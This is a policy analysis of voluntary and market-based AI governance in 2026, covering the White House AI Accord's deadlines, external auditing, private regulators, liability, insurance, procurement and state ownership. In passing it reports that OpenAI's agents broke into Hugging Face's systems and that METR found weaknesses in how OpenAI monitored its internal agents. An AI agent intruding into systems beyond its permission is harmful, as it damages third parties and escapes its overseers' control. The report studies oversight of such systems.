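| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether all six companies will use the same minimum |
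| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether it will happen, since the companies only "will aim to" hold it |

The quoted words in the last row come from the White House statement, as reported by CNA (2026). None of the deadlines had arrived by 6 December, so there is no record of compliance yet. The hiring deadline looks easy to meet. The Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, so an assessment like the one METR made inside Anthropic in October might count.

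The accord is about a page long and omits most of what would make its promises enforceable. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it includes no penalties, no agency to supervise compliance, no standards for an auditor's independence and no duty to publish audit reports. It also doesn't specify what a board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem, so a company could receive a damning report and release the model the next day. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method. One company's auditor might try to break its safeguards while another's only reads the paperwork, and both companies could say they had passed.

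Wang and colleagues recommended in 2025 that future commitments be precise, aimed at the right companies and open to public verification. The December dates make the Accord more precise, and most of the signatories build frontier models. Verification is still the weak point, because the companies have agreed to announce only one of the five items, the roadmap. They could fix this with little effort by following another of the study's suggestions, a public report, six months after signing, on what each company had done and whether it would have done it anyway.

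The task force is also due to publish a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That is about 1 February, the day after the last deadline, and would be an obvious time to say who had complied.

### Do promises lead to laws or replace them?

Supporters of voluntary commitments have long described them as a first step. When the first seven companies signed in 2023, the Center for AI Safety hoped, in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, that the commitments would help lead to binding measures.

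There is good evidence that voluntary safety commitments can prepare the way for law. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks, and lawmakers then built on them in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. Legislators could require frameworks knowing that companies were able to write them. The external audits in the Accord could help in the same way, since Congress could learn from a few rounds what auditors need to see and how long the work takes.

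But lawmakers mostly wrote the easier parts into law. SB 53, for example, lets each company decide whether its framework includes a pause. Anthropic has also put its legal obligations into a separate compliance document, so it can presumably rewrite its voluntary policy without breaking the California law.

Critics fear that promises reduce the demand for law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, sees the Accord as a turn from the government scrutiny that Trump ordered in June to what he called "self-policing". The timing also looks suspicious, because Trump signed the Accord on the day a Senate vote on a binding bill failed.

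The Accord can't have caused that deadlock, though, since the main Senate negotiations had stalled before the signing. Earlier promises also didn't stop the EU, California or New York from legislating. Promises are probably most harmful when a government already doesn't want to regulate and needs a justification. They can also outlast binding measures. Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' 2023 commitments to the White House remained in place, with nobody in government checking whether the companies kept them.

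Anthropic's reasoning for dropping its commitment to pause is one of the better arguments for a law. Its policy states that its industry-wide recommendations would probably be best carried out by third parties governing all the relevant developers, and it promises to follow those recommendations when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. A law that bound those competitors would remove its main reason for holding back. Williams and Freund think this reasoning should lead Anthropic to press harder for regulation than it does. A law in one country wouldn't reach every competitor, which is why Anthropic also wants governments to harmonise their rules.

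## Can auditors, insurers and courts do part of the regulator's work?

Six companies promised in the Accord to hire external auditors, but the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as one. Several proposals for governing AI depend on such a definition. They would have private organisations do much of the checking that a regulator normally does, and would rely on lawsuits and insurance premiums to punish careless developers. The state would write fewer detailed rules, but almost every proposal would require it to pass a law first.

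### The Dynamic Governance Model

*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the fullest versions of this idea, the Dynamic Governance Model. The Harvard Kennedy School working paper draws on interviews with people in Congress and the technology industry, and on an analysis of 150 AI bills from the 2023–2024 Congress, none of which became law.

The government first chooses a policy goal. A public-private partnership of companies, academics, officials and civil society groups turns the goal into evaluation standards. Independent auditors then compete for the work of checking whether companies meet them. If a company fails an audit or its system hurts someone, agencies and courts decide who is responsible and what they owe. Responsibility would depend on how much control each party had, so a developer might be liable for a design flaw and a hospital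 for using the system unsafely. Audit findings and court rulings feed into the next revision of the standards.

The researchers illustrate the model with the electricity that AI data centres use, a problem that both Congress and the industry want to solve. Congress would tell the Energy Department to set efficiency benchmarks, reward better hardware and designs, and build testbeds for improvements. The department would then bring together other agencies, technology companies, investors, unions and affected communities to agree on standards within a fixed period. Companies would follow the standards voluntarily at first. After a trial period the government could require its own suppliers to meet them, and Congress could make audits compulsory. A company that failed an audit might lose research funding or tax breaks, pay a fine, or have to correct the problem, and the government could publish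 the violation.

There is good reason to want outside auditors. Energy Star, the American efficiency label for appliances, used to let manufacturers certify their own products. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, obtained the label for a series of made-up products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The Environmental Protection Agency has required independent certification since 2011.

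Electricity use is easier to audit than AI risk, though, because anyone can read a data centre's consumption off a meter. Auditors judging the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon would need standards that researchers are still developing. Carvão and colleagues also expect the audit market to take years to develop and probably decades to mature, while METR's time horizons are growing about tenfold a year. They respond that the parts of their proposal can be adopted separately, so a government could start with voluntary standards and a few pilot audits. It could, but the penalties would still have to wait for Congress.

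### Licensing private regulators

Regulatory markets go further, because private bodies would choose the methods of regulation as well as check compliance. Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark developed the idea. The state would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to choose one but could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and Hadfield and Clark expect them to invent new tools, some of which would use AI.

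Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, explain why the state has to stay involved. Companies know much more about the technology than officials, but how much risk a society should accept is a political decision, and a private standards body represents only its members. Only a government can bind companies that don't want to join, decide who is liable for harm, and revoke a bad regulator's licence.

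Ball's proposal borrows heavily from Hadfield and Clark but makes joining voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies that are technically skilled and independent of industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards and audit its member developers once a year. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over what other people do with their models. If a criminal used a certified model to plan a fraud, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer.

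Ball's safe harbour doesn't cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from a developer's own use of its models. It probably wouldn't have protected OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them itself. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as removing the protection above $500 million of damage, or having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

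Ball offers this reward because he thinks lawsuits are a poor way to police the misuse of a general-purpose technology. Nobody can sue a phone company when a swindler uses its lines. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money, who may not be most at fault, and roughly half of the money awarded in American injury suits goes to lawyers and administration. The point about money is stronger than the comparison with phones, because a phone company doesn't know what its callers are about to say, while an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor what customers ask for.

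Companies that can choose their regulator may choose the most lenient. Under Ball's proposal, if a private regulator ignores its clients' failings, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses its protection from lawsuits. This would give careful companies a reason to avoid lax regulators. But there are so few frontier developers that one regulator might certify half of them, and a commission would hesitate to expose several innocent companies to lawsuits. A regulator with only a few clients would also be reluctant to anger any of them.

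Hadfield and Freedman propose that the private verifiers design and run the tests. A developer could then no longer pick easy tests, but it could still pick a lenient verifier. A government could solve that by assigning verifiers to companies, but that would remove some of the competition that is supposed to make the system cheap and inventive.

### What state legislatures did with the idea

State lawmakers have mostly adopted private verifiers but dropped or weakened the legal protection meant to reward certification. The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm from an AI model that a private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, the bill offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove (California Senate Appropriations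 Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025).

The June 2026 version of California's SB 813 would have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The state Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records this objection and lists the bill's supporters. The sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. Freedman runs Fathom, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper.

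Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much reduced act on 9 September, with no commission. A state agency will set criteria for "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, but no company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A court could probably have considered the audit anyway, so the act keeps little of the original bargain.

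A companion law, AB 1405, may matter more. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 anyone who carries out AI audits for compliance with California law must first register with the state. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months.

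An Illinois law requires large AI developers to pay for an outside audit every year from 2028. *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, points out that the law contains no system for licensing auditors and casts doubt on whether anyone is ready to do the work. Big accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls but have little experience with frontier models. Specialist AI testers have that experience, but many have research ties to the developers, and the law bars auditors who share a financial interest with the company.

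| State | Stage reached in 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| California | Signed in September | Voluntary verifiers that the state approves; compulsory registration of AI auditors from 2029 |
| Illinois | Signed in July | Compulsory yearly audits of large developers from 2028 |
| Connecticut | Passed by the legislature in May | A voluntary pilot; verified companies get support for their case in court |
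| Virginia | Signed by April | A study of whether to set up such a system |
| Ohio | Bill introduced | A presumption of reasonable care for developers that submit to verification |

The Virginia and Connecticut entries come from press releases by Fathom (2026), which supports both measures. The Ohio entry comes from Hadfield and Freedman.

It makes some sense for California to set criteria for verifiers before requiring AI audits. Legislators there had tried repeatedly to require audits, including in an early version of SB 53, but none of those requirements had become law by July 2026. In a letter opposing AB 1405, industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", and the Assembly committee concluded in its analysis that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how. But few people will train as AI auditors if there is no demand for them, and Illinois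 has now created some by requiring audits. The two laws could complement each other, since Newsom has ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027, before the first Illinois audits.

### How deep do audits go?

Audits of frontier developers vary a lot in what they can establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has access to it.

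One paper on auditing frontier AI proposes four levels of assurance. At level one, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level two, they get more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risk across the organisation. The paper recommends level one for frontier AI generally and level two soon for the leading companies. At level four, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels three and four aren't feasible yet, so a clean audit today can't exclude the possibility that the company has hidden something important.

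Audits also go out of date quickly. A developer may change a model or the software around it within days of the audit, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three nonprofit testers that would probably get some of the work. This gives them an interest in expanding auditing, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

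In autumn 2026, two developers let outside assessors in for longer stays. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees, and compared the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

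OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Longer access helps auditors. In October METR reported weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, which it could hardly have found by testing a public product. A company's right to redact can still keep a lot from readers, as it did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. No law requires either arrangement. METR now works inside both companies, which suggests that few organisations can do this job. Newsom's order asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether California should place verifiers inside frontier companies.

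### Who should pay the auditor?

METR investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. METR would have had trouble investigating OpenAI's models without using them, so some dependence was unavoidable. But an auditor that needs money from the company it audits has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

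California lets auditors charge reasonable market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This stops the crudest form of pressure, but a company can still punish a harsh auditor by hiring a different one the next year. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

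Anthropic has suggested government funding or a common pool for audits, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A pool seems the best of these options, especially if someone other than the developer chose the auditor. Developers would pay in according to their size, and the auditor's income wouldn't depend on pleasing any one of them. A law would also need to require developers to supply the models and the computing time.

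An audit can also go wrong by being too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. A narrow audit would do more damage under a scheme like Ball's, because it would also give the company a defence in court.

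### Making developers pay for harm

People harmed by an AI system can already sue in some cases. Ball thinks ordinary injury law almost certainly applies to frontier developers for at least some harms, though courts and legislatures have not yet settled which ones. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025).

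Senator Josh Hawley wants federal liability as well. On 30 September, the day after the Accord, he told a Senate hearing that AI is a product and that companies should be held responsible for the damage when they make it recklessly. His examples were agents that crash a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank. MeriTalk reports that his planned bill would make companies liable for agents they design recklessly, and users liable for agents they deploy recklessly. The bill would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. His office hadn't said when he would introduce it.

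Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Depending on its wording, the civil part of Hawley's bill might therefore add little to what victims can already do in state courts. The criminal part would be a bigger change. Almost any capable AI agent could commit a crime, so a prosecution would probably depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A court would need some standard to judge that, which auditors could help to provide.

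Hawley and Ball are less opposed than they seem, because Ball's safe harbour wouldn't protect reckless companies either. They differ more over companies that are merely careless. Ball would protect these companies from suits over misuse if they had a certificate, while Hawley's plan, as he described it, doesn't deal with them.

A harder problem for any liability scheme is that the worst accidents could cost more than the company is worth. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If a developer has $50 billion and causes $500 billion of damage, the victims get at most a tenth of what they lost. The company also has too little reason to be careful, since it loses the same $50 billion whether it causes $500 billion of damage or $5 trillion.

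Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has suggested a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024). When a smaller accident showed that a company had risked a much worse one, the court would add punitive damages for that risk, so the company would pay while it still had the money. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of an event nobody has seen, and two juries might well disagree by a factor of a hundred. Ball worries about this unpredictability, and says one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

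### Insurance as a form of regulation

Unlike an auditor, an insurer has its own money at stake. An insurer that covers a developer's accidents can charge a risky company more, inspect its controls, refuse cover until it fixes a fault, and make it pay the first part of any loss. Insurers in other industries have also written safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws.

But insurance can make people less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, measures the benefit of regulation by insurance as the gain from insurers' precautions minus the loss from moral hazard. The result isn't always positive. Critics have found insurers that undercharged to win customers, accepted superficial compliance, or encouraged clients to hide information that might count against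 them in court.

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company but says it didn't fund the research, thinks insurance can do the most good when an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt outsiders rather than customers. Companies have a reason to protect customers even without insurance, because customers can abandon a product that harms them, but outsiders have no business to withdraw. Companies racing for market share and run by optimistic founders are also likely to neglect small chances of disaster. An insurer could make them take those risks seriously, but whether it does depends on the kind of risk, the client, the insurer and how insurers compete.

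The main weakness of relying on insurers is that AI risk is hard to price. Suppose an insurer covers $10 billion of damage from an AI accident. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If it's 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 million. Ten years without an accident would hardly help the insurer decide which estimate is right, because the probability of that is 99% in the first case and 90% in the second.

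Even an insurer that knew the odds would need the $10 billion available. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, cover would cost $500 million a year, 50 times the expected loss at the lower rate. Insurers normally reduce this cost by using the same capital to back many unrelated risks, such as earthquakes in different countries. AI accidents may be related, since one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of customers on the same day.

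Unclear liability law adds to the uncertainty. Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers can't price AI risk until governments settle who is liable. Ball recalls that American liability law became so unpredictable in the 1980s that makers of vaccines and aeroplanes struggled to afford or even get insurance. Some insurers have already asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on those requests quickly.

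### What nuclear insurance can teach

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Congress later amended it, operators of large reactors must buy as much liability insurance as the private market offers, about $500 million per site in 2024. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the other reactors each pay a share afterwards, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The two layers total about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress must decide what to do about any remaining costs. In a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims are compensated without having to prove fault.

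This system partly avoids the pricing problem. Nobody has to predict the exact cost of a meltdown, because most of the money comes from the industry after the event. This also gives each operator a reason to care whether the others are careful. Private insurers inspect the plants too.

The evidence from nuclear insurance is limited, however. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, too little to draw on the larger layer of coverage. The limit on liability also works as a subsidy, since the public bears the risk above it. Insurers have never been the main safeguard, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor and can shut it down.

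Trout's plan for frontier AI resembles the nuclear system. Congress would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. The requirement wouldn't extend to everyday mishaps. One specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover all the developers. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by setting up its own insurance company, because it would only be paying itself. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the government requires it.

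Ball and Trout both rely on private oversight, but Ball wants several private regulators so that they compete, while Trout wants a single insurer so that it can't lose clients to a cheaper, laxer rival. Trout's reasoning seems stronger for a handful of companies and a risk nobody can price well. A mutual insurer owned by the developers might go easy on them, but making each developer pay for the others' accidents would reduce that danger, as it does for reactor operators.

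A fund of this kind would still be far too small for the worst cases. To match the nuclear industry's $16 billion fund, six developers would have to promise about $2.7 billion each, which the biggest could probably afford. That would cover an accident 16 times as costly as the $1 billion at which the FRONTIER Act starts to count property damage as catastrophic, but an engineered pandemic could cost trillions of dollars.

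## Can governments steer AI by buying, funding and protecting it?

Unlike compulsory insurance for AI developers, new terms for government purchases of AI would not need a vote in Congress, because the White House budget office already issues rules on how agencies buy it. However, a company that dislikes the terms can avoid them by not selling to the government.

### How purchasing could work

The obvious template is FedRAMP, a programme that approves cloud computing services for federal use, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole security check. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes how the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, could extend it to AI developers. Officials would first set an impact level, depending on how sensitive the data was and what the agency would use the model for. The developer would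 write a plan showing how it met the controls for that level, and an accredited outside firm would test them. Officials would then grant or refuse an authorisation, valid for perhaps two years. During that time the developer would have to scan for weaknesses, report incidents and be reassessed after any major change to the model. If it left a serious fault unrepaired, officials could suspend or revoke the authorisation.

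This would close a gap. At the time of the RAND study, agencies could already use models such as GPT-4o and Claude through approved clouds, but the approval covered only the cloud, not the laboratory that trained the model, so the check would have missed tampering during training.

It is difficult to decide how strict the security requirements should be. RAND has a five-level scale for protecting model weights, and the top two levels are meant to stop hostile states. The proposed scheme would require up to level 3 for models that handle personnel records, level 4 for law enforcement data and level 5 for secret intelligence. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), no company met even level 3 in 2024. An intelligence agency that applied the scheme strictly that year would have had no eligible supplier.

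A company will also accept only the conditions that a contract makes worthwhile. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, so even the full $200 million would have been about 1.5% of it. That share has probably fallen since, unless federal spending has grown as fast as the company. Companies also have reasons other than money to want government business. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered their chatbots to agencies for a token $1 that summer, presumably for the foothold and the reputation. A government can probably get companies to accept audits and better security in return for its business, but would struggle to make them delay a model.

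A buyer can also use its power to weaken safeguards, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.

### Trading security help for better protection

AI developers can buy good security, but they depend on the government for classified intelligence about who is planning to attack them. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government share this intelligence through a single official contact, and have the NSA and CISA test a developer's security by attacking its systems as a hostile state would. The government could also help vet employees, as it already does for transport workers. In return, the developer would better protect its model weights.

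Some of this is now American policy. A memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June 2026 directs the Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include joint testing and technical support. The memorandum also directs officials to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, so the government is offering to help protect companies whose models it wants to use.

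Experts tend to rate this kind of exchange highly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and other fields. The participants ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing AI, and ranked joint investment by governments and laboratories sixth. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that several of the recommendations could expand the company's market.

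Government help alone is unlikely to get a company to the top of RAND's security scale, because the strictest measures would change how a laboratory works. Belfield describes government sites where staff work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, answer questions about their finances and drug use, and need permission to travel. A company that imposed these measures on its own would lose recruits to its competitors and slow its research. American law also prevents it from turning away non-citizens unless the government requires it to. Belfield therefore doubts that companies will reach level 4 or 5 unless the government both compels and helps all of them. Voluntary help could still bring them closer.

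### RAND's four security models

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts before comparing four ways of protecting frontier AI. Their ratings count only the burden on industry, so the last column below adds the burden on taxpayers and the public.

| Model | Who has to take part | Security the researchers expect | Who bears the cost |
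|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer, with duties that rise with computing power | High | Developers, including smaller ones; taxpayers fund the regulator |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to agencies | Medium | Those developers, which may pass it on in their prices |
| Industry consortium that certifies members | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Members, who pay for controls and audits |
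| Self-regulation with closer collaboration | Nobody | Low | Taxpayers, who fund the help; the public, which bears the remaining risk |

The first model would need a new law. Developers that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would face regular audits and government attempts to break in, while the smallest developers would only register their models, meet basic standards and certify themselves. Example fines run from $100,000 for late paperwork to $10 million for a critical failure, plus perhaps $5 million for every day it continues. The researchers suggest capping the total at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. A company with revenue of $10 billion would reach that cap of $200 million after 38 days, far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

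The consortium could publish a member's failures or expel it, but members could respond by leaving. The industry-led regimes in the case studies, such as the one for North America's electricity grid, depended on powers that governments had authorised, and the AI industry has no equivalent powers.

Mitch and colleagues correctly conclude that self-regulation places no burden on developers, but this is partly because other people carry the risk. If a hostile state steals a model, the company loses part of its lead, and everyone else faces the consequences.

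These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. All four models also deal with security, and a perfectly guarded AI system can still do harm if its owner sells it too early. Within those limits, authorisation for federal use looks like the best first step because officials could start without Congress. But developers that don't sell to the government could ignore it, so it is a poor substitute for the first of the four models if the aim is to prevent theft of the most dangerous systems.

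### The cybersecurity clearinghouse

The government can also help protect everyone else from what AI can do. Models now find software flaws very quickly, and several teams may report the same one. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, a central service that collects and checks reports of flaws, removes duplicates and helps decide which flaws to fix first. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, 12 days late.

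Reports of software flaws come in through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which helped the government build it, according to The Record. Automated tools, including AI, analyse and rank the reports. Analysts at the institute's coordination centre can then work with the software's maker on a fix before disclosing the flaw. The government mainly contributes its knowledge of which flaws hostile states and criminals are most likely to use.

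Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in June that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system at risk. Bessent replied that Trump's AI order balanced innovation and safety well, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

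There is little public evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. At the launch, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws. Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) reported that officials wouldn't name the companies involved. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found experts divided over whether it was worth having. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, said that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it was a really important job for the government. Alex Stamos, security chief at the security company Corridor, saw no need for a new body because Congress had already given the job to CISA, and the administration could rebuild that agency instead.

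Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software flaws, warned that the coordination centre had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She wanted officials to record a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped." The government doesn't appear to have published one, or any count of flaws that Gold Eagle has helped to repair. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury didn't specifically request 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

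In November, the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that patches for AI-discovered flaws had caused outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies. A service that ranks repairs should help prevent such outages by showing a bank which patches are urgent and which can wait for testing. The outages suggest that Gold Eagle was too small to do this or that too few companies used it.

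A central store of unrepaired flaws is also very attractive to attackers, as Moussouris pointed out. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) has since reported a breach of a Treasury system. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, though Carnegie Mellon runs the platform that receives the reports. Companies will share their worst flaws only if they trust the government to keep them secret, so the breach could discourage them from sharing even if it had nothing to do with Gold Eagle.

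### Paying for research and computing power

A company has little reason to fund safety research that helps its competitors as much as itself, so governments pay for some of it. Britain put £100 million into the body that became UK AISI in 2023. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

Governments spend far more on computing power. The EU's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, and in February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise another €20 billion for very large AI data centres. Britain promised in January 2025 to expand its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. The United States has been more cautious. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource to give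 academics computing time and data, but the National Science Foundation began with a much smaller pilot in January 2024.

Even the European sums look small compared with the industry's. Belfield estimated that a data centre able to train the largest models of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Public money goes much further on testing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168, so £15 million would pay for more than 100,000 such runs, excluding staff costs.

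Computing time doesn't give researchers access to a company's unreleased models, or to versions without safeguards, so a government that wants independent safety research has to negotiate that access as well. Large public data centres could even add to the danger if governments use them mainly to help local companies catch up with the frontier. Governments could reduce that risk by attaching conditions, such as requiring anyone who trains a large model on public computers to let the state's testers examine it.

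### Should states own frontier AI?

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, takes public investment furthest. He proposes a partnership in which the United States, allied democracies and the leading companies would develop frontier AI together. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with allies and private contractors, and which he admits is notorious for delays and cost overruns. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a weaker comparison because frontier AI has much greater military uses. The partnership would grow in five stages:

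1. The governments agree on funding, partners and a site, and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. The partnership builds a computing cluster and trains one frontier model, with risk assessments throughout.
3. If that goes well, the members pay for a bigger cluster and a new model, deciding again every year or two whether to continue.
4. Private and national projects join. Nobody bans them from working alone, but chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership.
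5. The partnership makes agreements with adversaries, chiefly China, which could monitor it to check that it isn't hiding a dangerous project.

Belfield expects several gains. The members would share the cost, and allies would contribute things America lacks, such as Taiwan's chip factories. With most rivals inside the project, the developers would feel less pressure to skip tests. A leader would also find it harder to start a secret training run if several governments had to know about it, which might reassure China.

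He ranks the partnership against private projects and a purely national one on seven properties. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The ranks are his own judgement, which he presents as a contribution to a debate.

The safety gain depends on the partnership having a clear lead. In April 2026, CAISI judged a leading Chinese model to be only about eight months behind the American frontier, so a partnership that spent an extra year on testing could lose its lead. Belfield also concedes that the partnership would be more bureaucratic than private companies.

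He also concedes that the project would concentrate power, perhaps reducing four frontier developers to one. He wants Congress and the courts to supervise it, and points out that rising costs are concentrating the industry anyway. Allies would have no formal vote, but they could object or leave. The option to leave would protect them less as the project succeeded, because by the fourth stage a country that left would also lose access to the best chips.

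Part-ownership would also give the state a stake in the models it is supposed to judge. A government that had borrowed billions to build a model would lose money by delaying it, and its testers would be assessing their own employer's investment. A similar conflict arose over chips in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. The government then earned money from exports it was supposed to restrict on security grounds. Belfield proposes that a new international agency oversee the partnership, which would help, though the agency would depend on many of the same governments.

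A state could get some of the control without the profits through a golden share, a special share that lets its holder veto certain decisions. For an AI developer, the veto might cover the release of a model that government testers had rated too dangerous. The US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 because a Japanese company needed its approval to buy the steelmaker. To get one from an American AI company by agreement, the government would have to offer something the company wanted just as much, and federal contracts are probably too small.

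## What happened when other industries shared risk assessment with the state?

Most of the arrangements described so far are only a few years old, so it is too early to know whether they prevent accidents. Banks, chemical makers, nuclear plants and airlines have shared safety work with governments for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Banks that calculate their own risk

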